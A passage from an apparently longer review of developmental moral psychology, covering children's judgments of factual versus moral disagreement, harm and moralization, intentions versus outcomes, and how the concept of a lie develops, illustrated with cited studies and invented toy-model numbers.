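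Children of all three ages took the characters' factual beliefs into account. The 5- and 7-year-olds were also more lenient towards an act when it came from a mistaken factual belief than when it came from a moral belief they rejected. So by age 5, children seem to separate factual disagreements from moral ones, which would mean that researchers are not the only people who make this distinction.

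Yet most of the time, the children still said that acts based on beliefs different from their own were wrong. The character's belief may make her less bad, but it doesn't make the medicine useless, and the children judged mostly by what they believed. Wainryb and Ford did not find the same leniency in the 3-year-olds, and this may have little to do with morals. Wainryb, Shaw and colleagues (2004) write in *Children's Thinking About Diversity of Belief in the Early School Years* that 3-year-olds tend to assume that a belief is a copy of reality. Children understand that a belief can be mistaken only at 4 or 5. A child who can't yet see how the first mother could be wrong about medicine has no reason to excuse her.

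### Tolerating a different opinion

Wainryb and colleagues also asked what children think of the disagreement itself. They told 96 children aged 5, 7 and 9 about pairs of characters with opposite beliefs. In the moral pair, Sarah thinks it's okay to hit and kick other children, and Sophie thinks it's wrong. Another pair disagreed about whether chocolate ice cream tastes good. The other pairs disagreed about a fact anyone could check, or about a fact nobody in the story had enough information to settle. For half of the children, the character whose belief they rejected was an adult.

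The researchers separated two questions that earlier studies had often merged: whether both characters can be right (relativism), and whether it is all right to hold a belief that the child rejects (tolerance). A person can be sure that Sarah is mistaken and still think she is entitled to her opinion, so a child who becomes more tolerant has not necessarily become less sure of her own values.

The 5-year-olds gave fewer relativist and fewer tolerant answers than the older children. At every age, however, whether children accepted a difference of belief depended on its subject. *Can only one person be right* (Heiphetz and Young, 2016) reports that the youngest children in such studies differed from older ones mainly over matters without an accepted answer, such as tastes, or why a particular dog isn't eating. Young children were as likely to say that only one side could be right about a moral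 question as about a factual one.

Heiphetz and Young then asked 84 children aged 4 to 6 and 49 adults the same questions about disagreements. Some disagreements had an obvious answer, such as whether it is better to share with someone or pull their hair. Others were close calls, such as whether it is worse to stomp on someone's foot or to hit them. Both groups were more likely to say that only one person could be right when the answer was obvious, but children said this more often than adults about moral disagreements in general. It seems much more likely that adults have met more people who disagree with them, and have learned to expect more than one defensible view, than that they have become less certain that hair-pulling is bad.

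Children of different ages can make different moral judgments because they know different things about the world or about other people's minds. We can explain all of these experiments without assuming that younger children have different values. But the experiments use acts that hurt people or treat them unfairly, which children already condemn, so they are unlikely to reveal a value that appears or disappears with age.

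### Wrong without a victim

The 1991 study in which Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked students about incest deliberately included other issues on which Americans disagree, such as abortion. Disagreement about abortion partly fits the informational account, because people who disagree about when a life begins may be equally opposed to killing. But two people can agree on every detail of how a fetus develops and still disagree about whether it is a person. They differ over what the word *person* applies to, which learning more biology may not settle.

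The informational account explains judgments about incest less well. The students who thought incest wrong everywhere seldom mentioned harm, so they may have resembled Cal. But the reasons people give are weak evidence of what led them to their judgments, as an experiment with younger children shows.

The psychologist Paul Rozin uses "moralization" to mean forming a value where there was none before. He and his colleagues found that disgust predicted people's moral beliefs about smoking and meat-eating better than concern for health did. We wouldn't expect this if people moralized cigarettes simply by learning that they cause disease. But someone who already thinks smoking is wrong may come to find it disgusting, and a survey of adults can't show which came first.

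Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, avoided this problem by using acts that no child could already have an opinion about. They showed 120 seven-year-olds from the Boston area 12 pictures of aliens doing odd things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a big puddle. Nobody in the pictures was hurt or upset. The children said whether each act was "wrong" or "OK".

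One group of 30 children only saw the pictures and heard what the aliens were doing. A second group also heard, after each act, that it was really disgusting and gross, and a third group heard that it was angering and irritating. The fourth group heard neither, but the testing room smelled of a foul spray, and the children sniffed a box with the same smell, supposedly to find out what the planet smelled like.

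An adult's words made a clear difference. The odds of a "wrong" answer were about three times as high in the disgust-talk and anger-talk groups as in the plain group. If a child in the plain group had a one-in-five chance of calling an act wrong, tripling the odds would raise it to three in seven. The smell alone had a smaller effect, which could easily have been due to chance, and children who thought the room smelled worse were no more likely to condemn the aliens. These results count against the idea that disgust alone is enough to create a moral judgment. They count less against Nichols's view that a feeling has to combine with a rule.

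The children who heard an adult's opinion may have acquired a new belief rather than a new value. They had no way of knowing what blue water does to a puddle on another planet. When an adult called it gross, a sensible child might have assumed the adult knew something and inferred that it makes the aliens sick. In that case, she already cared about sickness, and the adult only gave her evidence that the water causes it.

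At the end of the session, the children explained why they had called an act wrong. Only 6% of the explanations in the disgust-talk group mentioned anything disgusting. In about a quarter of the explanations across all the groups, children said that the act hurt others, and in another quarter they said that it was unfair or got in someone's way, though the pictures showed none of this. The proportions did not differ reliably between the groups.

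Rottman and colleagues conclude that the children had little insight into what had changed their minds and gave the reasons people normally give for calling something wrong. They may well be right, but the figures are also consistent with the informational reading. The children who heard an adult's opinion called more acts wrong, and if the same share of their explanations mentioned harm, they must have mentioned harm more often in total. Perhaps the adult's words made them readier to see harm in any act. The children also had only two answers to choose from. Nobody asked whether an act would still be wrong if the aliens' leader allowed it, so some children may have thought that the aliens were merely breaking a custom.

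### Dogs, pigs and people

Studies of how children value animals more clearly suggest that the concern itself may change. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues ran two studies with 622 people, made up of children aged 5 to 9 and adults, who were asked whether to save some number of humans or some number of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults chose one human over even a hundred animals. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. The children cared less about pigs, but most still chose ten pigs over one human.

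An adult who saves one person over a hundred dogs values the person's life more than the dogs' lives, while a child who saves ten pigs over one person values the pigs' lives more. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn the common view that humans matter more than animals late, and probably from their society. Paul Bloom, a coauthor, had argued in *Just Babies* that reason and culture teach children to care about strangers as well as family, but growing up seems to make people care less about animals relative to humans.

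*The Development of Speciesism* (2022), by Luke McGuire and colleagues, extends the comparison to farms and food. Speciesism means giving a creature less moral weight because of its species. The researchers questioned 479 people in three groups, aged 9 to 11, 18 to 21 and 29 to 59. The children showed less speciesism than either group of adults and were less likely to classify farm animals as food. They also thought that farm animals should be treated better and that eating meat was less acceptable.

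A defender of the informational account could say that children have mistaken beliefs about animals. In picture books, pigs talk, go to school and love their mothers. A child who thinks a pig has plans for next week may be following the same principle as an adult, which is to save whoever has the most to lose. Researchers could test this by asking adults whether they would still save the human if the pig thought and felt as richly as a person. If they would, their beliefs about pigs' minds do not explain their choice.

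The farm results are harder to explain by children's ignorance. Adults probably know more than ten-year-olds about how farmers keep and kill pigs, and if they were equally concerned for pigs, this knowledge should have made them more critical. Instead, they were more accepting. Adults may also have learned facts that favor farming, such as that many farmers depend on meat for a living, and they may weigh more concerns at once. Both studies also compared people of different ages at one time, so today's ten-year-olds may keep views that their parents never held. Still, the change of category matters, because someone who comes to think of a pig as food may not consider what it feels, even though she has learned nothing new about the pig.

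### People who don't believe the story

Cal's row in the table holds only if he agrees to imagine that nobody gets hurt. In Jonathan Haidt's best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people who hear the story say the siblings did wrong and mention the risk of deformed babies. When an interviewer reminds them of the contraception, they look for another reason, and some end up saying they just know it's wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and it seems to show that some condemnation doesn't depend on harm.

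Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in 2015. As Rottman and colleagues summarize their results, true dumbfounding is rare, because people don't accept that sex between siblings could be harmless, so they keep mentioning possible harms. In the toy model, suppose a reader has a concern of 10 about harm. In the story the chance of harm is 0, but she can't quite believe that and puts it at 0.3, so her verdict is 3. A researcher who thinks she accepted the story will conclude that she has a separate objection of 3, when her only objection is to hurting people.

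She can believe the ending and still think the act was wrong because it was risky. A driver who goes home drunk and hits nobody has still done wrong, because he could not have known that he would be lucky. Julie and Mark also took a risk with their relationship, and the storyteller says only afterwards that it turned out well. The toy model therefore has to stipulate that there was no chance of harm, not just that no harm resulted.

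This objection weakens much of the evidence for harmless wrongs, including the students' answers about incest. It also creates a problem for the informational side. When a researcher changes a fact and the verdict changes too, the participant must have accepted the new fact, and the verdict must have depended on it. When the verdict stays the same, the participant may have a separate concern, or may not have believed the researcher.

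Rampy's *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions* (2015) illustrates the second situation. Participants read about a government, either the United States, Iran or an invented country called Kasbara, that violated the rights of a minority. If background beliefs shaped people's judgments, liberals and conservatives should have reacted differently depending on the country, but their judgments did not differ significantly across the versions. Rampy takes this to support the view that moral judgments come from quick intuitions, but it may only mean that changing the country did too little to change what participants believed about the violation itself. Rampy claims to make only a small contribution to settling the question, which is about what the result supports.

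### Harm that follows from the verdict

The informational account assumes that people condemn an act because they already believe it is harmful. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that the influence runs in both directions. They think people always judge an act by comparing it with a template, in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The more harmful an act looks, the more immoral it seems. But when an act seems immoral and has no obvious victim, people tend to supply one, which makes the act seem worse.

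A few more invented numbers show how this affects the evidence. A woman objects to an act for a reason unrelated to harm, and this objection adds 2 points to her condemnation. Her concern about harm has a weight of 10, but at first she sees no chance of harm. Suppose each point of condemnation makes her think harm 0.05 more likely. Her initial condemnation of 2 leads her to see a 0.1 chance of harm, which raises her condemnation to 3. That raises the chance she sees to 0.15 and her condemnation to 3.5, and so on until the chance settles at 0.2 and her condemnation at 4. If a researcher questions her then, half of her condemnation appears to come from a belief about harm, even though she would have seen no chance of harm without her original objection.

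Schein and Gray deny that people have quick intuitions that an act is wrong when they see it as harmless. In one sense this supports Turiel, because it implies that everyone cares about harm and that people disagree about what is harmful. But if moral disapproval creates some beliefs about harm, then a disagreement about the facts may come from a disagreement in values. The devout son in Bhubaneswar and the people in Liu and Ditto's study of capital punishment may have formed their beliefs this way.

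*Representations of moral violations* makes the related proposal that Turiel's theory describes the features people attach to an act once they have classed it as a moral violation, such as being harmful in itself. Other theories explain why people class different acts as violations. If this is right, the traits that predict people's moral values, such as their politics and how analytically they think, should also predict which acts they see as intrinsically harmful. Those differences in perceived harm would not be differences of information in Wainryb's sense.

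Researchers therefore need to give people a belief about harm before they have a verdict to justify. Rottman and colleagues came close to this in their second study. They showed the alien pictures to another 30 seven-year-olds, and an adult gave a reason against each act before the child judged it. The adult said that the act hurt others, was unfair to them, hurt the one who did it, or was weird and unnecessary. Children in the first study had supplied these reasons, so the researchers could match some of them to acts that children had often explained that way, and others to acts that hardly any child had explained that way.

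Children called an act wrong more often when the reason was about hurting or obstructing others than when it was about something else. The adult spoke first, so the children's verdicts can't have produced the belief. The children were no more likely to condemn an act when the reason fit it than when it didn't, so they don't seem to have checked whether the claim was plausible. As Wainryb's account predicts, a new belief about harm changed the verdict, although a seven-year-old has little chance of checking a claim about another planet.

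About three months later, 28 of the children came back, and a different adult showed them the pictures without giving any reasons. They called fewer acts wrong than before, but Rottman and colleagues report that some of the new judgments had lasted. The reasons about other people no longer had an extra effect. The children condemned acts they had been told were weird as often as acts they had been told hurt someone. Some of them may have forgotten the reason and remembered only that the act was wrong. If so, a child can form a moral judgment from a factual belief and keep the judgment after forgetting the belief, and correcting the belief later might not change her mind.

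## How children come to weigh intentions as well as outcomes

To judge what someone did, a child has to work out what that person knew and was trying to do. Piaget studied this with pairs of stories. In the best-known pair, John opens a door to come in to dinner and knocks over fifteen cups that he didn't know were behind it. Henry breaks one cup while trying to take some jam when his mother is out. Piaget asked children which boy was naughtier.

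*Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* reports that children of 6 and 7 tended to choose the boy who did more damage as the naughtier one, while older children chose the one with the worse intention. Piaget found the same pattern with a large ink stain made by accident and a tiny one made on purpose. He thought that young children judge by damage because people get punished for damage, and that they start to consider intentions when they want to please other people rather than just obey them.

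The cups are a confusing test because Henry didn't mean to break anything either. A child has to compare fifteen broken cups with one broken cup and a forbidden attempt to get the jam. With simpler tasks, psychologists have found that even 3-year-olds can take intentions into account. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, 3- and 4-year-olds watched live shows in which puppets tried to help or hinder another puppet. When the outcomes were the same, both age groups judged the puppets by their intentions. When outcomes and intentions conflicted, the 4-year-olds still did, but the 3-year-olds did not distinguish between the puppets.

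Researchers call this growing attention to intentions the outcome-to-intent shift, and they disagree about what causes it. The toy model needs a second term to show why:

*blame = (weight of harm × harm done) + (weight of ill will × ill will the child sees)*

Suppose John did 9 points of harm and meant none, while Henry did 1 point of harm and showed 6 points of ill will (these numbers are invented).

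| | Weight of harm | Weight of ill will | Ill will seen in John | Blame for John | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Leo | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| An adult | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Mia and Leo both say that John is naughtier. Mia uses a different standard from the adult's, while Leo uses the adult's standard but wrongly thinks that John knew about the cups. A third child might agree with the adult about everything and still answer "John" because she thinks the question is about who made the bigger mess. Researchers have explained the shift in each of these three ways.

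### A new idea of wrongness

Cushman and colleagues think the child's concept of wrongness changes. They tested 293 children aged 4 to 8 at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one pair of stories, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror, while another boy throws a ball at the mirror and misses, and the ball lands in the box. The experimenter checked that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened. She then asked whether the boy should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy".

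The researchers asked both questions because answering either one takes the same understanding of the boy's mind. If children only get better at understanding other people's minds, both answers should come to depend on intentions at about the same time. If children acquire a new idea of wrongness that depends on intentions, their answers about naughtiness should change first and those about punishment later.

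The share of children who condemned accidents fell by about 40 percentage points between ages 4 and 8. Among children who heard the failed attempt first, about 70% condemned it at every age. Counting only each child's first answer, 53% said that the boy who had caused an accident should be punished, but only 34% said that he was naughty. For failed attempts, 77% said that the boy was naughty and 56% said that he should be punished. The 4-year-olds did not show this difference between the two questions. The gaps between the punishment and naughtiness figures, added together for accidents and failed attempts, rose from 26 points at age 5 to 46 at age 8.

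They then tested which answer changes first. Once they knew whether a child called an accident naughty, the child's age barely helped predict whether they would punish it. Judgments of naughtiness accounted for 98% of the link between age and punishment, whereas judgments of punishment accounted for only 27% of the link between age and naughtiness. The order of the questions also affected children's answers about punishment, but hardly affected their answers about naughtiness. Only 30% of children wanted to punish an accident if they had just judged whether the boy was naughty, compared with 52% of those who answered the punishment question first. The 4-year-olds did not show this effect.

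The result resembles a change that Susan Carey, one of the researchers, described in children's biology, where a single idea of "not alive" splits in two. A 4-year-old seems to have one idea that covers both naughty and punishable acts. An older child has two, and uses the idea of naughtiness to decide who deserves punishment. On this account, the child's criterion for wrongness changes, but she still cares about harm. Adults care about outcomes too. In one of the researchers' examples, two nannies each leave a baby in a hot car. One baby lives because the car's vents happen to stay open, and the other dies because the vents close. People tend to think that the nannies behaved equally wrongly, but they would punish the second nanny far more.

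Four-year-olds condemn a failed attempt to cause harm even though nobody gets hurt, which seems at odds with judging by outcomes. The researchers suggest that young children disapprove if they see either a bad act, such as a shove, or a bad result. To excuse an accident, though, a child has to notice that the person didn't intend harm and understand why that matters. The evidence that young children object to bad acts themselves is mixed. In one study, they mostly thought it was fine to hit an animal that likes being hit, but in another, they mostly thought it was wrong to hit a person who can't feel hurt.

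The study is stronger than most in this field, but it compared different children at one time, so it can't show that any single child changed her mind about naughtiness first and punishment later. The growing gap between the two answers may also have a simpler explanation. An 8-year-old who says an accident isn't naughty but should be punished may be repeating what she has learned about how parents behave.

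### What did he think was in the bag?

Melanie Killen and her colleagues (2011) attributed part of the shift to children's improving theory of mind. *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (Ochoa, Rodini and Moses, 2022) describes the story that Killen's group told to children aged 3 to 8. A boy helping his teacher clear the tables throws away a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. The researchers asked what the boy believed was in the bag, whether he thought he was doing something all right, and whether he should get into trouble.

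Children who didn't understand that the boy had a false belief were more likely to think he had bad intentions and to say he should get into trouble. Like Leo, they may judge people by their intentions but be wrong about this boy's. They have made a wrong assumption about what someone else knows, and correcting it should change their verdict without changing their moral concepts.

Most 5-year-olds knew what the boy mistakenly believed, yet they rated his intention as only neutral. Children didn't rate it as clearly positive until they were 7 or 8. Ochoa and colleagues suspected that some children had no reason to assume he meant well, since the story never said so. In their own stories, the character states his aim. Bobby finds a kitten in a bucket and a skunk in a bin, and says that he wants to make Jacob happy or, in another version, upset. The animals then swap places, sometimes while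 Bobby is away, so he may hand over a skunk when he means to give a kitten.

In their first study, with 64 children, 5-year-olds who understood Bobby's mistake judged him by what he had meant to do. The 4-year-olds who understood it often did not, and they did no better than 4-year-olds who hadn't understood it. When the researchers made the task easier in a second study with 109 children, the 4-year-olds who understood false beliefs also judged his intentions correctly. Children of both ages had more trouble deciding whether a time-out, a treat or nothing fit his intention. When explaining their choices, children who understood false beliefs mentioned what the character thought or wanted 39% of the time, no more often than children who didn't understand them. Adults did so 88% of the time.

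Proft and Rakoczy (2019), in *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, offer a reason for the delay. They point out that researchers lump together two kinds of unintended harm. In one of their stories, the wrong fertilizer ruins Grandma's flowers, either because Kathrin trips and knocks it off the shelf or because Maja uses it deliberately, mistaken about what is in the box. To excuse Kathrin, a child only needs to see that she didn't act on purpose. Maja did act on purpose, so to excuse her the child has to work out from her false belief that she didn't intend to kill the flowers, and then that this makes her less to blame.

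Children of 5 and 7 took more account of a character's state of mind when she had an accident like Kathrin's than when she made a mistake like Maja's. Adults treated the two alike. In two further studies, Proft and Rakoczy explicitly asked children to make each inference, and found that they could in principle take a false belief into account much as they did an intention. The researchers conclude that children have the ability but often don't use it because the reasoning is long. The same children cared less about intentions when the broken rule was only a convention.

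These findings mostly suggest that the child's idea of wrongdoing stays the same while she gets better at applying it. They fit Wainryb and Ford's experiment, in which 5-year-olds were already more lenient towards people who acted on a mistaken factual belief. But they don't rule out a change of concept. A child who knows that Maja made a mistake, but needs an adult's prompting to see that it matters, may not have connected blame with knowledge before. It is hard to tell from her answer whether the prompt reminded her of the connection or taught it to her.

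### Good boy or good result?

A study by Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001) seemed to offer some of the clearest evidence that children judge by outcomes. In one of its stories, Kevin wants to scare Rob by giving him a tarantula, but gives him a puppy by mistake. The researchers asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" They found that 69% of children aged 3 to 7 judged acts only by how they turned out. So did 92% of the adults, which should have raised doubts about the finding, because adults do blame someone who tries to frighten another person and fails by accident.

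Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (2016), argue that the wording of the original question produced this result, because it is okay to give someone a puppy whatever Kevin intended. They told stories from this study and a similar one from 1996 to 138 British children and 31 adults. Each person answered the original question about two stories and a new question, such as "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?", about two others. The table shows the percentage of judgments that followed the character's intention rather than the outcome.

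| Age | "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" | "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?" |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 3 | 54 |
| 5–6 | 5 | 71 |
| 7–8 | 5 | 84 |
| Adults | 2 | 88 |

With the old question, age made almost no difference, because people at every age were judging the gift. With the new one, a slight majority of judgments followed intentions even at 4 or 5. The wording also affected answers to a later question, which was worded the same for everyone, about whether the character should get into trouble. Of these answers, 48% followed the outcome after the old question and 36% after the new one.

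When someone judged punishment by the outcome, the researchers asked whether the parents should tell the child off if they found out what she had been trying to do. Children aged 4 and 5 changed to an answer based on intention 72% of the time, and adults 93%. Some may at first have been predicting what parents who didn't know the child's intention would do. If so, the gap between naughtiness and punishment in the Boston study may partly reflect what children believe about parents. Nobes and his colleagues acknowledge that their extra question may also have reminded people of the intention they had overlooked.

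The wording of the question explains why some studies found hardly any shift, even by adulthood, but not why the shift happens. With the better question, the share of answers in line with intentions still rose from 54% at age 4 or 5 to 88% in adulthood. Cushman and colleagues, like Piaget, had also asked about the boy rather than the result, and they found that younger children condemned accidents more than older children did.

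### Setting the explanations against each other

In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* (2017), Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt kept the better question and changed one more thing at a time. In their first experiment, they asked 75 people what the character had tried to do, corrected anyone who got it wrong, and then immediately asked for a judgment. If young children judge by outcomes only because they forget or miss intentions, this should lead them to give intentions more weight.

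Many of the youngest children had lost track of the stories. Of the 4- and 5-year-olds, 60% got at least one of 12 questions about them wrong. After the children made their judgments, the researchers found that about a quarter of this group's answers that seemed to be based on outcomes probably came from misunderstanding or forgetting the intention. Earlier researchers would have counted a child who made this mistake as not caring about intentions.

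Young children may blame people for accidents because they assume carelessness. A child might think, for example, that John could have opened the door more gently, and may take more broken cups as a sign of more carelessness. In a second experiment, with 99 people, the researchers tested this by also saying that the character had been careful. Children aged 4 to 6 still said about a third of the time that he hadn't been, and the researchers corrected them before asking for a judgment.

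In the two experiments, the changes made judgments about punishment depend more on intentions than they had in the 2016 study. In the second experiment, children from 5 or 6 judged punishment much as adults did. But the changes made no detectable difference to judgments of whether the character was good or bad. In those judgments, even 7- and 8-year-olds distinguished less sharply than adults between someone who meant well and someone who meant harm. This could reflect a change in the concept, since these children knew what the character intended and had heard that he was careful. It could also mean that children are more hesitant than adults to call anyone "really, really bad".

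Another group tested whether children fail to hold back a reaction to the harm they see. In *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* (2016), Gvozdic and colleagues trained children aged 5 to 8 to think about what a character had intended, and also warned some of them not to focus too much on the consequences. Nobes and colleagues (2017) report that this training led children to judge mainly by intentions, as adults do. Children could hardly respond so quickly to a reminder if they had no idea that intentions matter. A short course of training is unlikely to build a new concept of wrongness, though it might strengthen one that is still forming.

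The explanations conflict most directly over the order of questions. In Boston, children based their judgments of punishment more on intentions after they had judged naughtiness. In another 2016 experiment, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Moore found the reverse: children and adults punished more in line with intentions when they answered the punishment question first. Cushman's account also predicts that outcomes affect adults' judgments of punishment more than their judgments of goodness, but Nobes and his colleagues found no sign of this. The laboratories used different stories and scales, so the experiment was not an exact replication. Even so, the order effect was one of the two main reasons for thinking that a new idea of wrongness reshapes ideas about punishment, and it now looks fragile.

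The evidence that children get better at tracking and using what other people think is therefore stronger than the evidence that they acquire a new concept of wrongness. Neither explanation suggests that they stop caring about harm. If their concept of wrongness does change, the change is probably in how they connect three things they already care about: what happened, what the person meant, and what should be done to that person.

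### Hurt feelings

Children's ideas about what counts as harm may also change. Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson studied psychological harm, such as giving a boy a present that frightens him.

The 3- to 7-year-olds in the study judged the frightening present to be bad, rating accidentally handing a friend a tarantula 1.79 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers also told stories with the usual reactions reversed, so that a puppy scared the boy who received it. The children's judgments still mostly followed the result, which suggests they were responding to the boy's fear rather than applying a general rule about puppies and spiders. The misleading question matters little here, because the issue is whether children see fear as a bad result.

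Other findings suggest that this ability develops later. Citing earlier research, Jambon and Smetana report in *Moral Complexity in Middle Childhood* (2014) that when harm is psychological, children younger than 7 or 8 have trouble considering the victim's point of view and the intentions of the person who caused it. They often find acts that cause distress more acceptable than acts that cause physical pain. According to Proft and Rakoczy, only children aged about 7 and older in Helwig's study judged frightening someone less harshly when the person did it because of a false belief.

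Emotional harm is harder to see than physical harm, and some feelings are harder to understand than others. Nobes and his colleagues left out Helwig's stories about clothing because these involve embarrassment and pride, which young children grasp less well than happiness and fear. A 5-year-old may not disapprove of embarrassing someone because she doesn't realise how unpleasant it is. Jambon and Smetana's experiment supports this reading. They told 76 children aged 5 to 11 about a child who either hit a friend or called the friend a bad name, and made clear that the name-calling hurt. The children did not judge hurtful words more leniently than hitting at any age. Children's idea of harm seems to widen mainly because they learn what hurts people, while their objection to hurting people appears to be there already.

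### Hurting someone to protect someone

Jambon and Smetana's experiment mainly tested when children accept harm that prevents something worse. In one story, a friend is shaking an inexperienced climber out of a tall tree. The main character asks the friend to stop, but the friend doesn't, and there isn't time to get help. So the main character hits the friend or, in the other version, calls the friend a bad name, and the friend runs home crying. In other stories, the friend is about to climb a ladder to a roof or push the main character underwater in a pool. For comparison, each child also heard about someone who hurts a friend to get a turn on a swing.

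Children of all ages condemned the selfish harm about equally. On a scale from 0 (acceptable) to 2 (very bad), they gave it an average rating of 1.71, compared with 1.08 for harm that protected someone. Ratings of the protective harm fell by about 0.17 with each year of age, or about half a point between ages 6 and 9. Older children also thought it deserved less punishment. Even the younger children saw some difference between the two kinds of harm, but older children saw a much larger difference.

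Earlier studies had found that 6-year-olds already forgave harm done for a good reason, and that this changed little as children grew older. Jambon and Smetana point out that some of the stories used in those studies hardly involved harm. In one, a child throws water on another to stop him from playing with matches, and getting wet doesn't hurt much. When a well-meant blow or insult makes the other child cry, children don't come to accept it until they are older.

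Their reasons help explain why. When discussing the protective harm, older children mentioned the hitting or name-calling less often than younger children did. Among those who heard about name-calling, older children were much more likely to mention that the main character was trying to protect someone. They were also more likely to weigh both sides, for example by saying that it isn't good to call people names but that this time it stopped somebody from falling. When the story involved hitting, age made no reliable difference to whether children weighed both sides, which the researchers had not predicted. Hitting may be such a clear offence that even older children found it hard to weigh against anything else.

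A child who considers only the friend's tears overlooks the fall the friend avoided. She has to imagine that fall, just as she has to imagine what John knew about the cups. Both judgments are easier for a child who can keep in mind something the story doesn't show. This would explain why older children judge harm that protects someone differently from younger children but agree with them about the swing, where there is nothing more to imagine.

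A more specific skill may also matter. The researchers asked the children whether the main character thought he was doing something all right. Children who said he did were more forgiving of the protective harm, even after the researchers accounted for age and for whether the child thought the character had wanted to hurt his friend. They were no more forgiving of the selfish harm. Children may forgive the character because they can see the situation as he does, or they may first decide that he did the right thing and then assume he would agree.

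## How the concept of a lie changes

Calling a statement a lie both describes and condemns it, whereas "hit" mostly describes and "naughty" mostly condemns. A researcher can therefore ask a child two questions about the same story, whether the speaker lied and whether it was bad to say that. A child may have a sensible attitude to the speaker but use the wrong word for what he did, or use the right word but have no particular attitude to him.

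On the usual adult definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. *Theory of Mind and Preschoolers' Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies*, by Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews, defines a lie by the speaker's belief and intention alone, as the philosopher Sissela Bok did. When the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked adults in 1981 which statements were lies, the answers depended most on what the speaker believed and least on whether the statement was actually false.

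An invented example shows how the conditions come apart. Some biscuits are in the blue cupboard, and Tom's sister asks him where they are.

| What Tom does | Is it false? | Does he believe it is false? | Does he mean to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows they are in the blue cupboard and says so | No | No | No |
| Thinks they are in the green cupboard and says so, to help | Yes | No | No |
| Knows they are in the blue cupboard and says green, to keep them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
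| Thinks they are in the green cupboard and says blue, to mislead her | No | Yes | Yes |

A child who thinks a lie is any false statement will count an honest mistake as a lie, but not a true statement that the speaker believes is false and says in order to deceive. An adult who goes by belief and intention will judge both cases the other way. They will agree that a deliberate false statement is a lie and an honest true statement isn't, so stories about plain truths and plain lies can't show which definition a child is using.

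### From false statements to dishonest speakers

Piaget reported in 1932 that the youngest children he questioned counted swear words as lies. Somewhat older children defined a lie as something untrue, including mistakes. One six-year-old told him that saying two and two make five is a lie, and still called it a lie after agreeing that the speaker had made a mistake. Children did not define a lie as something deliberately false until about age 10 or 11.

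Piaget thought young children's moral judgments went wrong in the same way. He told them about a boy who says he saw a dog as big as a cow, and another who falsely tells his mother that he got good marks at school. The younger children tended to think the first boy was naughtier, because no dog is that big. Older children chose the second, because his mother would believe him.

In 1990, Ruth Strichartz and Roger Burton varied all three conditions of the adult definition separately. Preschoolers and first graders judged mostly by whether the statement was true, adults judged mostly by what the speaker believed, and fifth graders were in between. Participants could also answer "something else", but Vendetti and colleagues note that Strichartz and Burton did not report any child choosing it.

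A recent study of 194 children, *If Someone is Wrong but Sincere, Is It a Lie?*, had a similar result. Children aged 5 and 6 were more likely to call a statement a lie if it was false, while 9- and 10-year-olds gave more weight to the speaker's intention. The researchers told the children whether the speaker meant to be honest, so misjudging the speaker's motives can't be the only reason the younger children used the word differently.

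### Calling it a lie without blaming the speaker

In 1984, Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner asked children both to label a statement and to judge the speaker. In their key stories, which resemble the second row of the table, a speaker wants to tell the truth but has a false belief, and so says something false. Most of the younger children said that he had lied, but when they decided what he deserved, they went by his good intention. Wimmer and his colleagues called this combination lexical realism and moral subjectivism, meaning that the children used the word "lie" according to the facts but judged the speaker by his state of mind.

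Later work makes it unlikely that the children's answers can generally be explained by a failure to understand that the speaker was mistaken. Perner and Wimmer (1987), in *Young Children's Understanding of Belief and Communicative Intention*, told children aged 4 to 7 about a character who wanted either to inform or to deceive someone about where an object was, but was wrong about its location. Most children, even at 4 or 5, could connect what the character did with whether he meant to inform or deceive.

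Most young children who decided that Tom had lied didn't condemn him, so their judgment of him must have come from something other than having learned that "lie" is a bad word. Piaget had assumed that a child who calls a mistake a lie also thinks the mistake is morally wrong. In the terms used for the four kinds of change, the children's criterion for "lie" still had to change, but they were already concerned that people shouldn't mislead each other on purpose.

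The word "lie" has some influence on children's moral judgments. In a 1985 follow-up, Wimmer, Gruber and Perner found that children were more likely to call a mistake immoral if they first had to label it as the truth or a lie. A child who has just said "lie" may feel that she ought to disapprove, so the best evidence of her attitude comes from asking her about the speaker before anyone uses the word.

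### Did the question hide what children knew?

Michael Siegal and Candida Peterson doubted that children were so far behind adults in how they used the word "lie". A child who hears only "Did he lie?" may think the adult wants to know whether the statement was true, and the question doesn't include "mistake" as an alternative. In 1996, Siegal and Peterson told preschoolers about mouldy bread with a spread covering the mould. One character had seen the mould and another hadn't, but both said the bread was fine to eat. When they asked whether each character had lied or made a mistake, many children answered correctly, including some 3-year-olds.

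If 3-year-olds already distinguish lies from mistakes, the children Wimmer studied may only have misunderstood a question. In that case, their moral evaluation of lying did not develop before their understanding of the word "lie".

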